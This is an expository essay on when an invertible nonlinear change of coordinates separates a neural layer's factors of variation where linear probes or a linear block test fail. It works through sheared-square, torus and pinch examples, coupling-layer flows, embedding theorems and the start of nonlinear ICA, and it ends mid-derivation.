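# Nonlinear factorization of neural activations: when an invertible change of coordinates separates a layer's factors and a linear test does not

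## Factors, coordinates and the tests applied to a layer

A layer of a neural network turns each input into a vector of numbers, the layer's activations. The inputs usually vary in far fewer ways than the vector has entries. For instance, pictures of a single object may differ only in where the object stands and which way it faces. Researchers call such variables factors, or factors of variation. They generate the input, and each can change while the others stay fixed. A layer is factorized (many papers say "disentangled") if its activations can be rewritten in new coordinates that fall into blocks, each depending on only one factor.

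Tests for factors differ in how much they allow a layer's activations to be rewritten. The strictest tests allow no rewriting and examine the layer's units one by one. Looser tests usually allow a linear change of coordinates, which means multiplying the activations by a matrix. A more liberal definition allows any invertible map, including nonlinear ones, so a layer can fail the linear test and still meet this definition.

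Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, write that people hope such layers will provide codes that humans can interpret, that make later learning tasks easier, and that let an experimenter intervene on one factor at a time. Their experiments on more than 12,000 trained models did not support the hope about later tasks. They also note that the field has no single accepted definition of disentanglement, so anyone who formalizes it has to choose one.

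Let $x_1, \dots, x_N$ be the factors and $\alpha(x_1, \dots, x_N) \in \mathbb{R}^D$ the activations, where $D$ is the number of units in the layer. This definition is valid only if the factors determine the input completely. If every picture also has a random background, the same factor values give different activations, and one must either count the background as another factor or accept noise in the activations.

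### From single units to blocks

In the most literal sense, a layer separates its factors when changing one factor changes one unit. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) uses a score of this kind. To compute it, one fits a predictor that recovers the factors from the code, then records how much each coordinate contributes to predicting each factor. The score ranges from 0 for a coordinate that contributes equally to all factors to 1 for a coordinate that contributes to only one.

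The code $(x+y,\; x-y)$ mixes two factors, $x$ and $y$. Half the sum of the coordinates is $x$ and half their difference is $y$, so one matrix undoes the mixing. The score is still 0, the worst possible, because both factors depend equally on both coordinates. Eastwood and colleagues use this kind of linear mixing to argue that ease of recovery should be measured separately.

Inside a network there is a good reason to forgive such mixing. The next layer starts by multiplying the activations by its own weights, and those weights can absorb any invertible matrix without changing the output. (The argument is not watertight. The nonlinearity that produced the activations acts unit by unit, so the original axes are not wholly arbitrary.)

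One coordinate per factor is also too few in some cases. Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings with the F-Statistic Loss*, give the example of an object's orientation $\theta$. Storing $\theta$ as a single number places 359° far from 1°, although the two orientations are nearly the same, while storing $(\sin\theta, \cos\theta)$ places them close together. They therefore keep modularity as a defining feature, meaning that each coordinate carries information about at most one factor, but drop the requirement that a factor occupy as few coordinates as possible.

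### The linear block test and the general definition

Both relaxations come together in an appendix by Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*. The linear version asks for an invertible matrix $U$ such that

$$\alpha(x_1, \dots, x_N)\, U^\top = [\beta_1(x_1), \dots, \beta_N(x_N)],$$

where each $\beta_j(x_j)$ is a block of one or more coordinates that depends on $x_j$ only. This is the linear block test. The appendix also permits a preliminary projection to fewer dimensions, for example by principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variance. That step can change the verdict, as the one-hot code further down illustrates.

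The general definition puts an arbitrary invertible map where the matrix was. The activations $\alpha$ are nonlinearly factorized with respect to $(x_1, \dots, x_N)$ if there exist

1. an invertible map $T: \mathbb{R}^D \to \mathbb{R}^D$, and
2. a partition of the indices $\{1, \dots, D\}$ into disjoint sets $I_1, \dots, I_N$,

such that in the new coordinates $\beta = T(\alpha)$, every coordinate with an index in $I_j$ is a function of $x_j$ alone.

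The partition includes all $D$ coordinates, so a layer fails if even one coordinate mixes two factors. However, a block need not determine its factor. The layer $\alpha = (|x|, y)$ passes although it loses the sign of $x$, and a layer that gives the same output for every input also passes. Ridgeway and Mozer found the same gap in their modularity score and added a second measure to check that the code covers every factor.

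$T$ is not unique either, since we can relabel the values inside any block. For unlabelled data, Locatello and colleagues prove that the ambiguity extends far beyond such relabelling.

Liang and colleagues call a layer that meets this definition functionally modular. They contrast this with structural modularity, where each factor has its own physically separate group of neurons (for example, when the weight matrix is block-diagonal) and the separation is visible in the network without any transformation. The code $(x+y,\; x-y)$ is functionally but not structurally modular.

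They also describe a partial version, in which a block may depend on several factors as long as it stays independent of the rest. With three factors one might find

$$T(\alpha(x,y,z)) = [\beta_{xy}(x,y),\; \beta_z(z)].$$

They expect this outcome when $x$ and $y$ are correlated in the training data, or when the architecture merges the two early. The idea is sensible, but the wording is imprecise. The formula has an added condition that cross-dependence among blocks be "minimal", but no threshold is given, and if a block may depend on all the factors, every layer qualifies. A claim of partial factorization therefore needs to state how the factors are grouped.

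### Diffeomorphisms and coupling layers

Invertibility alone is a weak condition, since an invertible map can send neighbouring points to distant parts of the space. The natural restriction is to diffeomorphisms, which are differentiable maps with a differentiable inverse. A differentiable map can have an inverse that is not differentiable. For example, $f(a) = a^3$ on the real line is smooth and invertible, but its inverse, the cube root, has a vertical tangent at 0, so $f$ is not a diffeomorphism. Diffeomorphisms preserve dimension, and composing two of them gives another diffeomorphism.

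To search for a suitable $T$ by training, one needs a family of diffeomorphisms with adjustable parameters. Normalizing flows are the standard choice. Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019), in *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference*, define them by the two conditions just given, invertibility and differentiability in both directions. If a flow $T$ turns activations $\alpha$ into $\beta$, the probability densities on the two sides obey

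$$p_\alpha(\alpha) = p_\beta(T(\alpha))\;|\det J_T(\alpha)|,$$

where $J_T$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of all partial derivatives of $T$, and the absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which $T$ stretches or shrinks a small volume around $\alpha$. One usually fixes $p_\beta$ as a standard normal distribution (hence "normalizing") and adjusts $T$ until the observed activations become as probable as possible. The vocabulary has settled: *Generative Models* (2026) builds flows on diffeomorphisms and on the push-forward, the distribution that results when a map moves every sample of another distribution.

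An ordinary neural network will not do as $T$. It need not have an inverse, and determinants of large matrices are expensive. Dinh, Krueger and Bengio (2014), in *NICE*, got round both obstacles with a device called a coupling layer. Split the vector into two parts $a$ and $b$, leave the first alone, and shift the second by an amount that depends on the first:

$$a' = a, \qquad b' = b + m(a).$$

To go back, subtract the same amount:

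$$a = a', \qquad b = b' - m(a').$$

Suppose $a = 2$, $b = 5$ and $m(a) = a^2$. The layer outputs $(a, b + m(a)) = (2, 9)$. From this output we can read off $a = 2$, compute $m(2) = 4$, and recover $b = 9 - 4 = 5$. These steps don't invert $m$, so $m can be any function, including a deep network with no inverse. The layer's Jacobian is triangular with ones on the diagonal, so its determinant is 1.

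A single coupling layer leaves half of the vector untouched, so one stacks several and swaps the roles of the two parts each time. At least three are necessary before every coordinate can influence every other, and the NICE experiments used four. Dinh, Sohl-Dickstein and Bengio (2016), in *Density estimation using Real NVP*, let the layer rescale $b$ as well as shift it:

$$b' = b \odot \exp(s(a)) + t(a),$$

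with $\odot$ for multiplication entry by entry. The inverse is just as cheap, the determinant is the exponential of the sum of the entries of $s(a)$, and the flow can now change volumes. Teshima, Ishikawa and colleagues (2020), in *Coupling-based Invertible Neural Networks Are Universal Diffeomorphism Approximators*, proved that flows built from such layers together with invertible linear maps can approximate a very broad class of diffeomorphisms. An experimenter who fits a large enough flow is thus close to working with the general definition itself, with all the freedom that it grants.

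### A sheared square

The smallest case in which matrix and flow disagree has two factors and two units. Let $x$ and $y$ vary independently and uniformly on $[-1, 1]$, and let the layer compute

$$\alpha = (a, b) = (x,\; y + c\,x^2)$$

for some constant $c \neq 0$. In the plane of activations the square of factor values has turned into a bent strip, with each vertical slice pushed up (or down) by $c\,x^2$.

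Any coordinate that a matrix can produce has the form $p\,x + q\,(y + c\,x^2)$. If it is to depend on $y$, then $q$ cannot be zero. But then the term $q\,c\,x^2$ comes along, and no multiple of $x$ cancels a multiple of $x^2$ over a whole interval. So no matrix isolates $y$, and the layer fails the linear block test. The curved map

$$T(a, b) = (a,\; b - c\,a^2)$$

sends the activations to $(x, y)$ exactly. It is a single coupling layer with $m(a) = -c\,a^2$, and its inverse adds the term back.

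To show how expressive flows are, Papamakarios and colleagues replace each coordinate in turn with its cumulative probability given the coordinates before it. Applying this general method to the sheared square in the order $a$, $b$ gives $(x+1)/2$ and $(y+1)/2$, which is the same $T$ up to rescaling. The order $b$, $a$ gives two coordinates that are just as independent but mix the factors.

Most published work fits linear probes instead of running the block test. Alain and Bengio (2016) popularised this method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They train a separate linear classifier to predict a label from one layer's activations, leaving the network itself unchanged. For a factor with continuous values, the probe is an ordinary linear regression, and the usual score is $R^2$, the share of the factor's variance that the regression accounts for. A score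 of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the mean. Liang and colleagues track this $R^2$ through the layers of their image decoder.

For the sheared square one can work the score out by hand. The factor $y$ has variance $1/3$ and $x^2$ has variance $1/5 - 1/9 = 4/45$. The first unit, $x$, is uncorrelated with both $y$ and $x^2$, so it gives a linear probe no help. What remains is to predict $y$ from the second unit alone, and the best score is the squared correlation between the two:

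$$R^2 = \frac{1/3}{1/3 + 4c^2/45} = \frac{1}{1 + 4c^2/15}.$$

This is 0.79 at $c = 1$ and 0.29 at $c = 3$. The layer contains all the information about $y$ at every value of $c$, and a probe that receives $a^2$ as an extra input predicts $y$ perfectly. The low value at $c = 3$ therefore doesn't show that the layer has lost most of that information.

At $c = 0.1$ the layer still fails the block test, even though the probe reaches 0.997. As written, the test fails a layer for any bend, even one too slight to matter, so anyone who applies it to a real network has to set a tolerance.

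### Where linear probes and the block test part ways

A linear probe tests whether a factor's numerical value is a linear function of the activations. The block test checks whether a matrix can transform the activations so that no factor affects another's coordinates. A layer can pass either test without passing the other, so the probe is not a graded form of the block test, even though both detect a problem with the shear.

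The first example is a layer with three units, $\alpha = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta, z)$, where the angle $\theta$ and a second factor $z$ vary independently. The layer passes the block test as it stands, with the first two units as the block for $\theta$ and the third as the block for $z$. But a linear probe for the angle does poorly. If $\theta$ is uniform around the circle, the best $R^2$ is $6/\pi^2$, or about 0.61, because a linear function of the units cannot match an angle that increases steadily around the circle and then drops by 360° at the starting point.

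The probe fails in large part because the target is written as $\theta$. A probe fit to $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$ instead scores 1 on both. Linear classifiers also succeed if the object is restricted to a dozen evenly spaced orientations and each orientation gets its own classifier, which is how Ridgeway and Mozer measure how explicit a code is. The orientations are then the corners of a regular polygon, and a straight line can separate any one corner from the rest.

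The opposite case is a one-hot code for pairs. Suppose $x$ and $y$ each take three values, and the layer has nine units, one for each pair $(x, y)$, with exactly one unit on at a time. Linear probes recover $x$ and $y$ perfectly, because $x$ is the sum of the nine activations, each weighted by the $x$-value its unit stands for, and likewise for $y$.

The block test fails because at least four of the nine new coordinates must depend on both factors. Only one unit is on for each pair $(x, y)$, so a weighted sum of the nine units equals that unit's weight. Each weighted sum is therefore a table of nine numbers, one per pair. Tables that depend on $x$ alone have three free entries, and so do tables that depend on $y$ alone. Constant tables belong to both kinds, so together the two kinds span $3 + 3 - 1 = 5$ dimensions. An invertible matrix must produce nine independent tables, and at most five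 of them can depend on only one factor. With ten values per factor, the maximum is 19 out of 100.

Here the preliminary projection matters. Keep only the sums over rows and columns of the table, five independent directions in all, and what is left passes the test. PCA will not find those directions, though. If all nine pairs are equally common, every direction apart from the constant one has the same variance, and there is nothing to rank. (A curved $T$ passes the full code with no trouble, since it only has to move nine isolated points, and one may wonder how much such a pass is worth.)

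Probes and the block test can also disagree on continuous codes. The layer $\alpha = (x, y, xy)$ has perfect linear probes for both factors, but it fails the block test because no linear combination that includes $xy$ depends on only one factor. In both examples, the layer has more coordinates than factors. When a layer has exactly as many coordinates as one-dimensional factors, and the factors vary freely over some region, perfect probes do guarantee that it passes the block test, because stacking their weights gives the matrix $U$. Real layers normally have a surplus, with hundreds or thousands of units and a handful of known factors, so perfect probe scores do not determine what the rest of the layer is doing.

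### Three reasons for a failed linear test

A disappointing linear result can come about in three ways, and they call for different responses.

A factor can be curved within its own subspace, for example an angle represented as a point on a circle. In this case some matrix separates the factors, the block test passes, and only the readout inside one block is nonlinear. One can find the circle's plane and compute the angle in it, without a map that combines different factors' coordinates.

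The sheared square mixes its factors reversibly, but the probe and the block test both fail on it, because separating the factors requires using one factor's coordinate to correct another's. The general definition is meant to cover this case. Liang and colleagues note that a network layer can likewise mix factors through an invertible operation, such as a block of a normalizing flow, without destroying the factor structure, because a later map can undo the mixing.

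*Information lost.* If a layer keeps only the average of $x$ and $y$, the inputs $(0.2, 0.4)$ and $(0.4, 0.2)$ produce the same activation, and no function of that activation can distinguish them. Liang and colleagues name pooling, saturating nonlinearities and reduction to fewer dimensions as operations that lose information, but whether they do depends on the activations that actually occur. A unit that sets negative values to zero loses nothing on inputs for which it stays positive, and reducing a thousand units to a hundred may lose nothing if the activations lie on a two-dimensional surface. Losing information also doesn't always entangle the factors. The layer $(|x|, y)$ from earlier loses the sign of $x$, and a linear probe for $x$ scores exactly 0, but each of its coordinates still depends on only one factor.

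A linear probe score alone does not show which of these has happened, as Alain and Bengio recognized from the start. By the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, a later layer cannot contain more information about the input than the layer that feeds it. Yet in ResNet-50, an image classifier, the validation error of their probes fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last layer probed. The later layers contain no more information about the label, but they present it in a form that a linear classifier can use. Some of this effect occurs even without training. In a small digit classifier with random weights, the layers reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

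Probes of increasing flexibility help to distinguish information that is missing from information that is hard to extract. Eastwood and colleagues plot a probe's error against its capacity. A noisy copy of the factors does fairly well with a linear probe and then stops improving, because the noise has destroyed some of the information. Raw images do badly at first but overtake the noisy copy once the probe is flexible enough. They applied the same method to autoencoders (networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it) on MPI3D-Real, an image set with seven factors. A code with five units reached only 0.75 on their scale of recoverable information, where 1 is complete, so some information was missing. Codes with 10 and 500 units reached 0.99 and 1.0, but scored 0.72 and 0.93 on ease of use. Part of that gap arises because a linear probe on 500 units has many more parameters to fit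 than one on 10.

Such curves distinguish lost information from information in a form that is hard to read out, but they do not distinguish a curved factor from mixed ones. A flexible probe with access to all the activations will recover the angle on the circle and the $y$ of the sheared square equally well, so one has to check whether a matrix separates the blocks.

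## When a separating map exists: a square, a doughnut and a pinched surface

The sheared square fails the linear block test, but a single coupling layer separates its factors. Differential topology, the study of shapes up to smooth deformation, gives a fairly complete account of which layers still fail when $T$ may be curved. Hardly any wide, smooth layer fails if it maps different settings of the factors to different activations.

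### Flattening a square

Suppose each of $k$ factors varies between $-1$ and $1$, so their joint values fill a box (a square when $k = 2$). Suppose also that $\alpha$ is a smooth embedding of this box into $\mathbb{R}^D$. Skopenkov, in *Embedding and knotting of manifolds in Euclidean spaces*, defines a smooth embedding as a smooth injective map whose derivative is injective at every point. The derivative condition means that changing the factors in any direction moves the activations at a nonzero rate.

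The disc theorem, which goes back to work by Richard Palais and Jean Cerf around 1960, guarantees that for any two smooth embeddings of a closed $k$-dimensional disc in a connected space, a smooth motion of the whole space carries one disc onto the other, point for point. If the disc has the same dimension as the space, the embeddings must also either both preserve orientation or both reverse it, because a smooth motion cannot reverse orientation.

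Now compare $\alpha$ with the flat embedding, which lists the factors and fills up with zeros. The motion ends in a diffeomorphism $T$ of $\mathbb{R}^D$ with

$$T(\alpha(x_1, \dots, x_k)) = (x_1, \dots, x_k, 0, \dots, 0).$$

Each coordinate depends on at most one factor, so the layer is factorized. If orientation rules out this map, the first coordinate can be $-x_1$ instead, and the layer is still factorized.

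The corners of a box are only a technical difference from a disc. A smooth embedding of the closed box extends slightly beyond its edges and remains an embedding there. This extended region contains a slightly larger box with rounded corners, and Wall shows in *Differential Topology* that rounding the corners of a product of two discs produces a disc.

The sheared square illustrates how the proof works. Shift the activations so that $\alpha(0) = 0$, and for $t$ between 0 and 1 define

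$$\alpha_t(x, y) = \frac{\alpha(tx, ty)}{t}.$$

This shrinks the square towards its centre and then magnifies the result. For $\alpha = (x,\, y + c\,x^2)$ it gives $(x,\, y + t\,c\,x^2)$, so the bend disappears as $t$ falls from 1 to 0. In general, the limit is the derivative at the centre, an injective linear map, which one can then turn and stretch until it is flat (up to a reflection when $k = D$). The proof in *Lectures on Differential Topology* (2019) likewise deforms both discs to the same linear embedding. The isotopy extension theorem, a standard result, then extends the motion of the disc to a motion of the whole space. Wall states the disc theorem for discs of full dimension, $k = D$, and thickening a lower-dimensional disc reduces it to this case.

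A layer may roll the square into a spiral or crumple it and still meet the general definition, as long as the map is smooth and the resulting surface doesn't touch itself. The same argument works for other factors that describe the same inputs, such as $u = x + y$ and $v = x - y$. Their joint values fill a diamond, which is also a disc with corners, and the layer embeds it just as smoothly. A different diffeomorphism therefore puts $u$ and $v$ into separate coordinates. So we cannot infer from the existence of $T$ whether the network works with $x$ and $y$ or with their sum and difference.

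### Finitely many activations

An experimenter sees activations for only a finite set of inputs, not the whole square. This leaves even more freedom in choosing the map, because in two or more dimensions a diffeomorphism can move finitely many distinct points to any distinct targets. In the plane, three coupling steps are enough.

Let the activations be $(a_i, b_i)$ and the targets $(p_i, q_i)$. Turn the plane, if necessary, so that the $a_i$ all differ, and choose a number $\varepsilon$ for which the values $q_i + \varepsilon p_i$ all differ too. Then

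1. add a function of $a$ to $b$, chosen so that $b_i$ becomes $q_i + \varepsilon p_i$ (a polynomial through the required values will do),
2. add a function of $b$ to $a$, chosen so that $a_i$ becomes $p_i$,
3. subtract $\varepsilon a$ from $b$, which leaves $q_i$.

As an example, take two factors that are each 0 or 1, and a layer that puts the four combinations in a row. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the steps give:

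| Factors $(x, y)$ | Activations | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (2, 0) | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 0) | (3, 0) | (3, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 1) | (4, 0) | (4, 1.5) | (1, 1.5) | (1, 1) |

This would be impossible with only one unit, because a continuous invertible map of the line either preserves or reverses the order of the points.

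The three steps would work equally well if someone shuffled the factor labels among the inputs, so perfect separation on the inputs used to construct $T$ shows only that their activations differ. One has to test $T$ on fresh inputs, where a map fitted to shuffled labels would fail. Success there is evidence that the fitting procedure worked, but it doesn't distinguish this layer from others that smoothly embed the square, because each of them has some $T$ that separates the factors on every input.

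### Two angles on a doughnut

A box has no holes. Angles are different, because they return to where they started. Let the factors be two angles, $\theta$ and $\varphi$, and let a layer with three units place them on the surface of a doughnut, which mathematicians call a torus:

$$\alpha(\theta, \varphi) = \big((R + r\cos\varphi)\cos\theta,\; (R + r\cos\varphi)\sin\theta,\; r\sin\varphi\big).$$

The angle $\theta$ goes around the hole, and $\varphi$ goes around the tube. The distance from the central axis to the middle of the tube is $R$, and the tube's radius is $r$. With $R = 2$ and $r = 1$, the surface doesn't touch itself, so different pairs of angles give different activations.

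Even so, no continuous invertible $T$ separates the angles. Suppose one did. It would divide three coordinates between two blocks, so one angle, say $\theta$, would get at most one coordinate. Changing $\theta$ while holding $\varphi$ fixed changes the activations, so the new coordinates must also change, because $T$ is invertible. The block for $\varphi$ stays the same, so the single coordinate for $\theta$ must take a different value at every angle. A continuous function on a circle cannot do this, because two arcs connect its highest and lowest points, and it takes every intermediate value on both.

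The argument uses only the number of coordinates and the continuity of $T$, so it covers every layer that embeds two angles in three units. A discontinuous $T$ could cut each circle open at 0° and lay it out as an interval.

Next, add a fourth unit $w$ whose output is always 0. Write the activations as $(X, Y, Z, w)$ and apply two steps:

$$w' = w + \sqrt{X^2 + Y^2} - R, \qquad (X', Y') = \frac{R}{R + w'}\,(X, Y).$$

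The square root is the distance from the axis, which on the torus equals $R + r\cos\varphi$. After the first step, $w'$ is therefore $r\cos\varphi$. The second step divides out the factor $R + r\cos\varphi$ that had tied $X$ and $Y$ to $\varphi$, and replaces it with the constant $R$. The result is

$$(R\cos\theta,\; R\sin\theta,\; r\sin\varphi,\; r\cos\varphi),$$

with two coordinates for each angle.

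We can check this at two points with the same $\theta$, one on the outer rim and one on the inner rim. At $\theta = 0$, $\varphi = 0$ the activations are $(3, 0, 0, 0)$. The distance from the axis is 3, so $w' = 1$, the scale factor is $2/3$, and the result is $(2, 0, 0, 1)$. At $\theta = 0$, $\varphi = 180°$ the activations are $(1, 0, 0, 0)$. The distance is 1, so $w' = -1$, the scale factor is 2, and the result is $(2, 0, 0, -1)$. Before the transformation, the first unit differed between the two points (3 and 1) although $\theta$ was the same. After it, the two coordinates for $\theta$ are $(2, 0)$ at both points.

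These are the coupling steps of the previous section's flows, first the shift of NICE and then the rescaling of Real NVP. As written, they fail on the axis and at $w' = -R$. The torus avoids both, since its distance from the axis lies between 1 and 3 and $w'$ lies between $-1$ and $1$. One can change the two formulas smoothly outside those ranges so that $T$ is a diffeomorphism of the whole four-dimensional space.

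The fourth unit contains no information about the input, but adding it makes a separating map possible. The three-unit layer already encoded both angles but had too few dimensions for an invertible map to separate them. A matrix still cannot separate them, because every linear combination that includes $X$ or $Y$ depends on both angles, with or without $w$.

### How much room is enough

Four dimensions are enough for this doughnut but not for every torus, because four-dimensional space also contains knotted tori that no diffeomorphism can turn into the standard one. Such knots disappear when the space has enough dimensions. Skopenkov gives the general result that any two embeddings of a closed $k$-dimensional manifold in $\mathbb{R}^D$ are equivalent when $D \geq 2k + 2$. A $k$-dimensional manifold is a space that looks like ordinary $k$-dimensional space near each point, and it is closed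 if it has finite extent and no edge, like a circle or a torus. Two embeddings are equivalent if a continuous motion of the whole of $\mathbb{R}^D$ carries one to the other. For smooth embeddings, the motion is smooth too.

The number $2k + 2$ comes from counting equations and unknowns. Suppose we move one embedding gradually towards the other. A collision occurs when two points of the surface are in the same place at the same time. Specifying two points and a time takes $k + k + 1$ numbers, and requiring the points to be in the same place imposes $D$ equations. If $D \geq 2k + 2$, there are more equations than unknowns, and a slight change to the motion avoids every collision.

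Factorization also requires an embedding in which the factors occupy separate blocks of coordinates. Every $n$-dimensional manifold embeds in $2n$ dimensions, by another theorem in Skopenkov's survey, so each factor can have a block twice its own dimension. The blocks together take up $2k$ coordinates, and zeros fill the rest. Every embedding is equivalent to this one, so a separating $T$ exists for each.

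With ten angles as factors, 22 units are enough, and a layer of 4,096 units is enough for 2,047 angles. If the factors form a connected manifold with $k > 1$, the bound drops by one, to $2k + 1$, so any smoothly embedded torus in five dimensions meets it.

A layer with fewer units than the bound may have no separating map, even if its activations preserve both factors. Suppose one factor is the kind of object, a cup or a spoon, and the other is its orientation $\theta$. The activations form two circles, so $k = 1$ and the bound is four. In a layer with three units, the circles can be joined like two links of a chain, which is Skopenkov's example of why the bound cannot be lower. A separating map would need two coordinates for $\theta$ and one for the kind of object, which would put the circles in parallel planes, where they are not linked. But no continuous invertible map of three-dimensional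 space can unlink them. With a fourth unit, a separating map exists because one circle can move past the other without touching it.

For wide layers, nonlinear factorization is thus almost the same as injectivity. Every smooth embedding passes. Conversely, if a layer passes and each block determines its factor, then two inputs with the same activations have the same blocks and hence the same factors, so the layer is injective. The two properties differ because an injective layer may not meet the condition on the derivative, and because a layer such as $(|x|, y)$ can pass even though one of its blocks has lost its factor.

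This makes the general definition a weak criterion for interpreting a network. In a layer thousands of units wide, a pass mostly confirms that the factors are still recoverable, which a sufficiently flexible probe would also show. The theorems don't limit how complicated $T$ may be. A layer that needs one mild shear and a layer that needs a hundred strongly distorting coupling steps both pass, although the factors in the first would be far easier for the next layer to use.

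### Layers with kinks

Many networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs $\max(z, 0)$ and has a kink at $z = 0$, so the smooth theorems don't cover their layers. Skopenkov also states the $2k + 2$ theorem for piecewise-linear maps, where injectivity alone makes a map an embedding. He notes that piecewise-smooth embeddings have the same classification, which matters when the pixels of an image vary smoothly with the factors and the kinks come from the network. The separating map in this version is piecewise linear or piecewise smooth.

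Sometimes $T$ must have kinks. Consider the layer

$$\alpha = \big(\max(x + y, 0),\; \max(-x - y, 0),\; y\big).$$

The first unit minus the second is $x + y$, and the third is $y$, so the layer is injective. Call the units $p$, $q$ and $y$. The map

$$(p, q, y) \mapsto (p - q - y,\;\; p + q - |p - q|,\;\; y)$$

is invertible and sends the activations to $(x, 0, y)$.

A diffeomorphism cannot separate these factors. If $y$ is fixed at $-x_0$, for any $x_0$ strictly between $-1$ and $1$, the activations abruptly change direction as $x$ passes through $x_0$. A diffeomorphism would preserve this kink in the new coordinates. The block for $y$ stays constant, so the kink must appear in the block for $x$, at $x_0$. Since $x_0$ was arbitrary, the block for $x$ would have a kink at every value between $-1$ and $1$. That is impossible, because a function with a slope on each side of every point can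 have kinks at only countably many points. Strictly requiring a diffeomorphism would therefore rule out a layer that has lost no information. For ReLU networks, $T$ should be allowed to have kinks, as in a flow whose coupling functions are ReLU networks.

### A pinched surface

Extra room doesn't help a layer that loses one factor at some values of another. The simplest example is

$$\alpha(x, y) = (x,\; x\,y)$$

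on the square. Where $x \neq 0$, one can recover $y$ by dividing the second unit by the first. At $x = 0$ the whole range of $y$ collapses to the single point $(0, 0)$, as if someone had pinched the square along its middle line.

If an invertible $T$ separated the factors, each coordinate in the block for $y$ would not depend on $x$. At $x = 0$ the activations are the same for every $y$, so each of these coordinates would have the same value for every $y$, and would therefore be constant everywhere. The transformed activations would then depend on $x$ alone. But at $x = 1$ the activations are $(1, y)$, which differ for different $y$, and an invertible map must keep them different, so no such $T$ exists.

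The proof doesn't depend on continuity or the number of units, so its conclusion still holds if we add a thousand units that always output 0 or allow the map to be discontinuous.

Adding a third unit that depends even weakly on $y$ makes the factors separable. The layer $(x,\; x\,y,\; \delta y)$ is injective for every $\delta \neq 0$, however small. Dividing the third unit by $\delta$ gives $y$, and subtracting $x$ times $y$ from the second unit then separates the factors. Wall cites Hassler Whitney's theorem that embeddings are dense among all smooth maps from a compact $k$-dimensional manifold to $\mathbb{R}^D$ when $D \geq 2k + 1$. Under that condition, an arbitrarily small change to a smooth layer can remove every pinch.

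No measurement of limited precision can distinguish $\delta = 0$ from a tiny $\delta$, and in practice the difference hardly matters, although the exact definition treats the two cases differently. At $x = 0$ only the third unit depends on $y$. With $\delta = 0.001$, an error of 0.01 in that unit puts the recovered $y$ off by 10, five times the width of its range, so $y$ is as unreadable there as it is with $\delta = 0$.

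### Pooling, saturation and projection

We can use the pinch to check the claim by Liang and colleagues that pooling, saturation and reduction to fewer dimensions destroy factorization. An invertible $T$ cannot restore what such a step has merged, but separating the factors doesn't always require restoring it.

If a factorized layer gives $(x, y)$ and $(x', y')$ the same activations, both blocks must agree, so $\beta_x(x) = \beta_x(x')$ and $\beta_y(y) = \beta_y(y')$. Replacing $x$ with $x'$ then leaves the activations unchanged at every value of $y$, and replacing $y$ with $y'$ leaves them unchanged at every value of $x$. A factorized layer can lose information only in this uniform way. The layer $(|x|, y)$, for example, gives $x$ and $-x$ the same activations at every $y$. A layer that computes the average of $x$ and $y$ is not factorized. It gives $(0.2, 0.4)$ and $(0.4, 0.2)$ the same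 activation, so factorization would require that changing $x$ from 0.2 to 0.4 never change the average, but $(0.2, 0.2)$ and $(0.4, 0.2)$ have different averages.

Saturation prevents separation in some layers but not in others. The layer $(\max(x, 0),\; y)$ maps all negative values of $x$ to 0 at every $y$, and it is already factorized. The layer $(\max(x + y, 0),\; y)$ loses all information about $x$ at $y = -1$, where the first unit is always 0, but preserves $x$ fully at $y = 1$. This is a pinch, so no $T$ separates the factors. Unlike the smooth pinch, it persists after a small change in the weights, because the unit still outputs 0 over much of the square.

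Whether pooling preserves factorization depends on what the picture contains and how much of it each average covers. Take a picture of 28 by 28 pixels with one blurred dot, several pixels wide, at position $(x, y)$. Averaging over blocks of 2 by 2 pixels leaves 196 numbers, and their centre of mass still gives the dot's position. Averaging over the whole picture gives practically the same number wherever the dot is, as long as it stays away from the edges. This loses the position, but a constant layer still technically satisfies the definition of factorization. Pooling destroys factorization in the cases between these extremes, when it removes one factor at some values of another.

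Projecting activations to fewer dimensions often preserves all the factors. Suppose that the activations form a smooth $k$-dimensional surface in $\mathbb{R}^D$, and that we project them along some direction to $D - 1$ dimensions. Two points merge only if the line between them is parallel to that direction. Pairs of points form a $2k$-dimensional family, and the possible directions form a $(D - 1)$-dimensional family. When $D - 1 > 2k$, almost every direction therefore avoids all these lines, and a similar count shows that the derivative remains injective. We can repeat this step until $2k + 1$ dimensions are left. With ten factors, almost every linear projection from a thousand units to 21 keeps all ten. If the factors fill a box or form a closed connected manifold with $k > 1$, the result also remains factorized, because $2k + 1$ dimensions are enough in those cases.

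Trained weights need not behave like a random projection, since training may favour directions that merge certain inputs. At small widths, a projection can also destroy factorization without merging any inputs. For example, removing the constant unit $w$ from the four-unit doughnut reduces four dimensions to three and discards no information, but no continuous $T$ can then give the two angles separate coordinates.

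## Two Gaussian sources and the limits of identification

Even when a separating map exists, an experimenter has to find it and be able to tell whether a trained map is the right one. Both depend on what the experimenter knows about the factors. Without labels, experimenters usually look for coordinates that vary independently of each other and hope that these are the factors.

This unlabelled problem is called independent component analysis (ICA). Hidden variables, the sources, vary independently, and an experimenter sees only mixtures of them. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of recovering each voice in a room with several conversations from microphones that pick up all of them. In nonlinear ICA, the mixing function may be any smooth invertible map, which is the appropriate assumption for a network layer.

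If the mixing is linear, the problem has a good solution. Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022), in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, restate the classical theorem that independence determines the sources up to their order and scale, as long as at most one of them is Gaussian (normally distributed). To see why, suppose each of two sources $s_k$ is a linear combination $B_{k1}t_1 + B_{k2}t_2$ of two other independent variables. The log density of independent variables is a sum of functions of one variable each, so differentiating it once by $t_1$ and once by $t_2$ gives zero. In terms of the source densities $p_k$, this means

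$$\sum_k B_{k1}B_{k2}\,(\log p_k)''(s_k) = 0.$$

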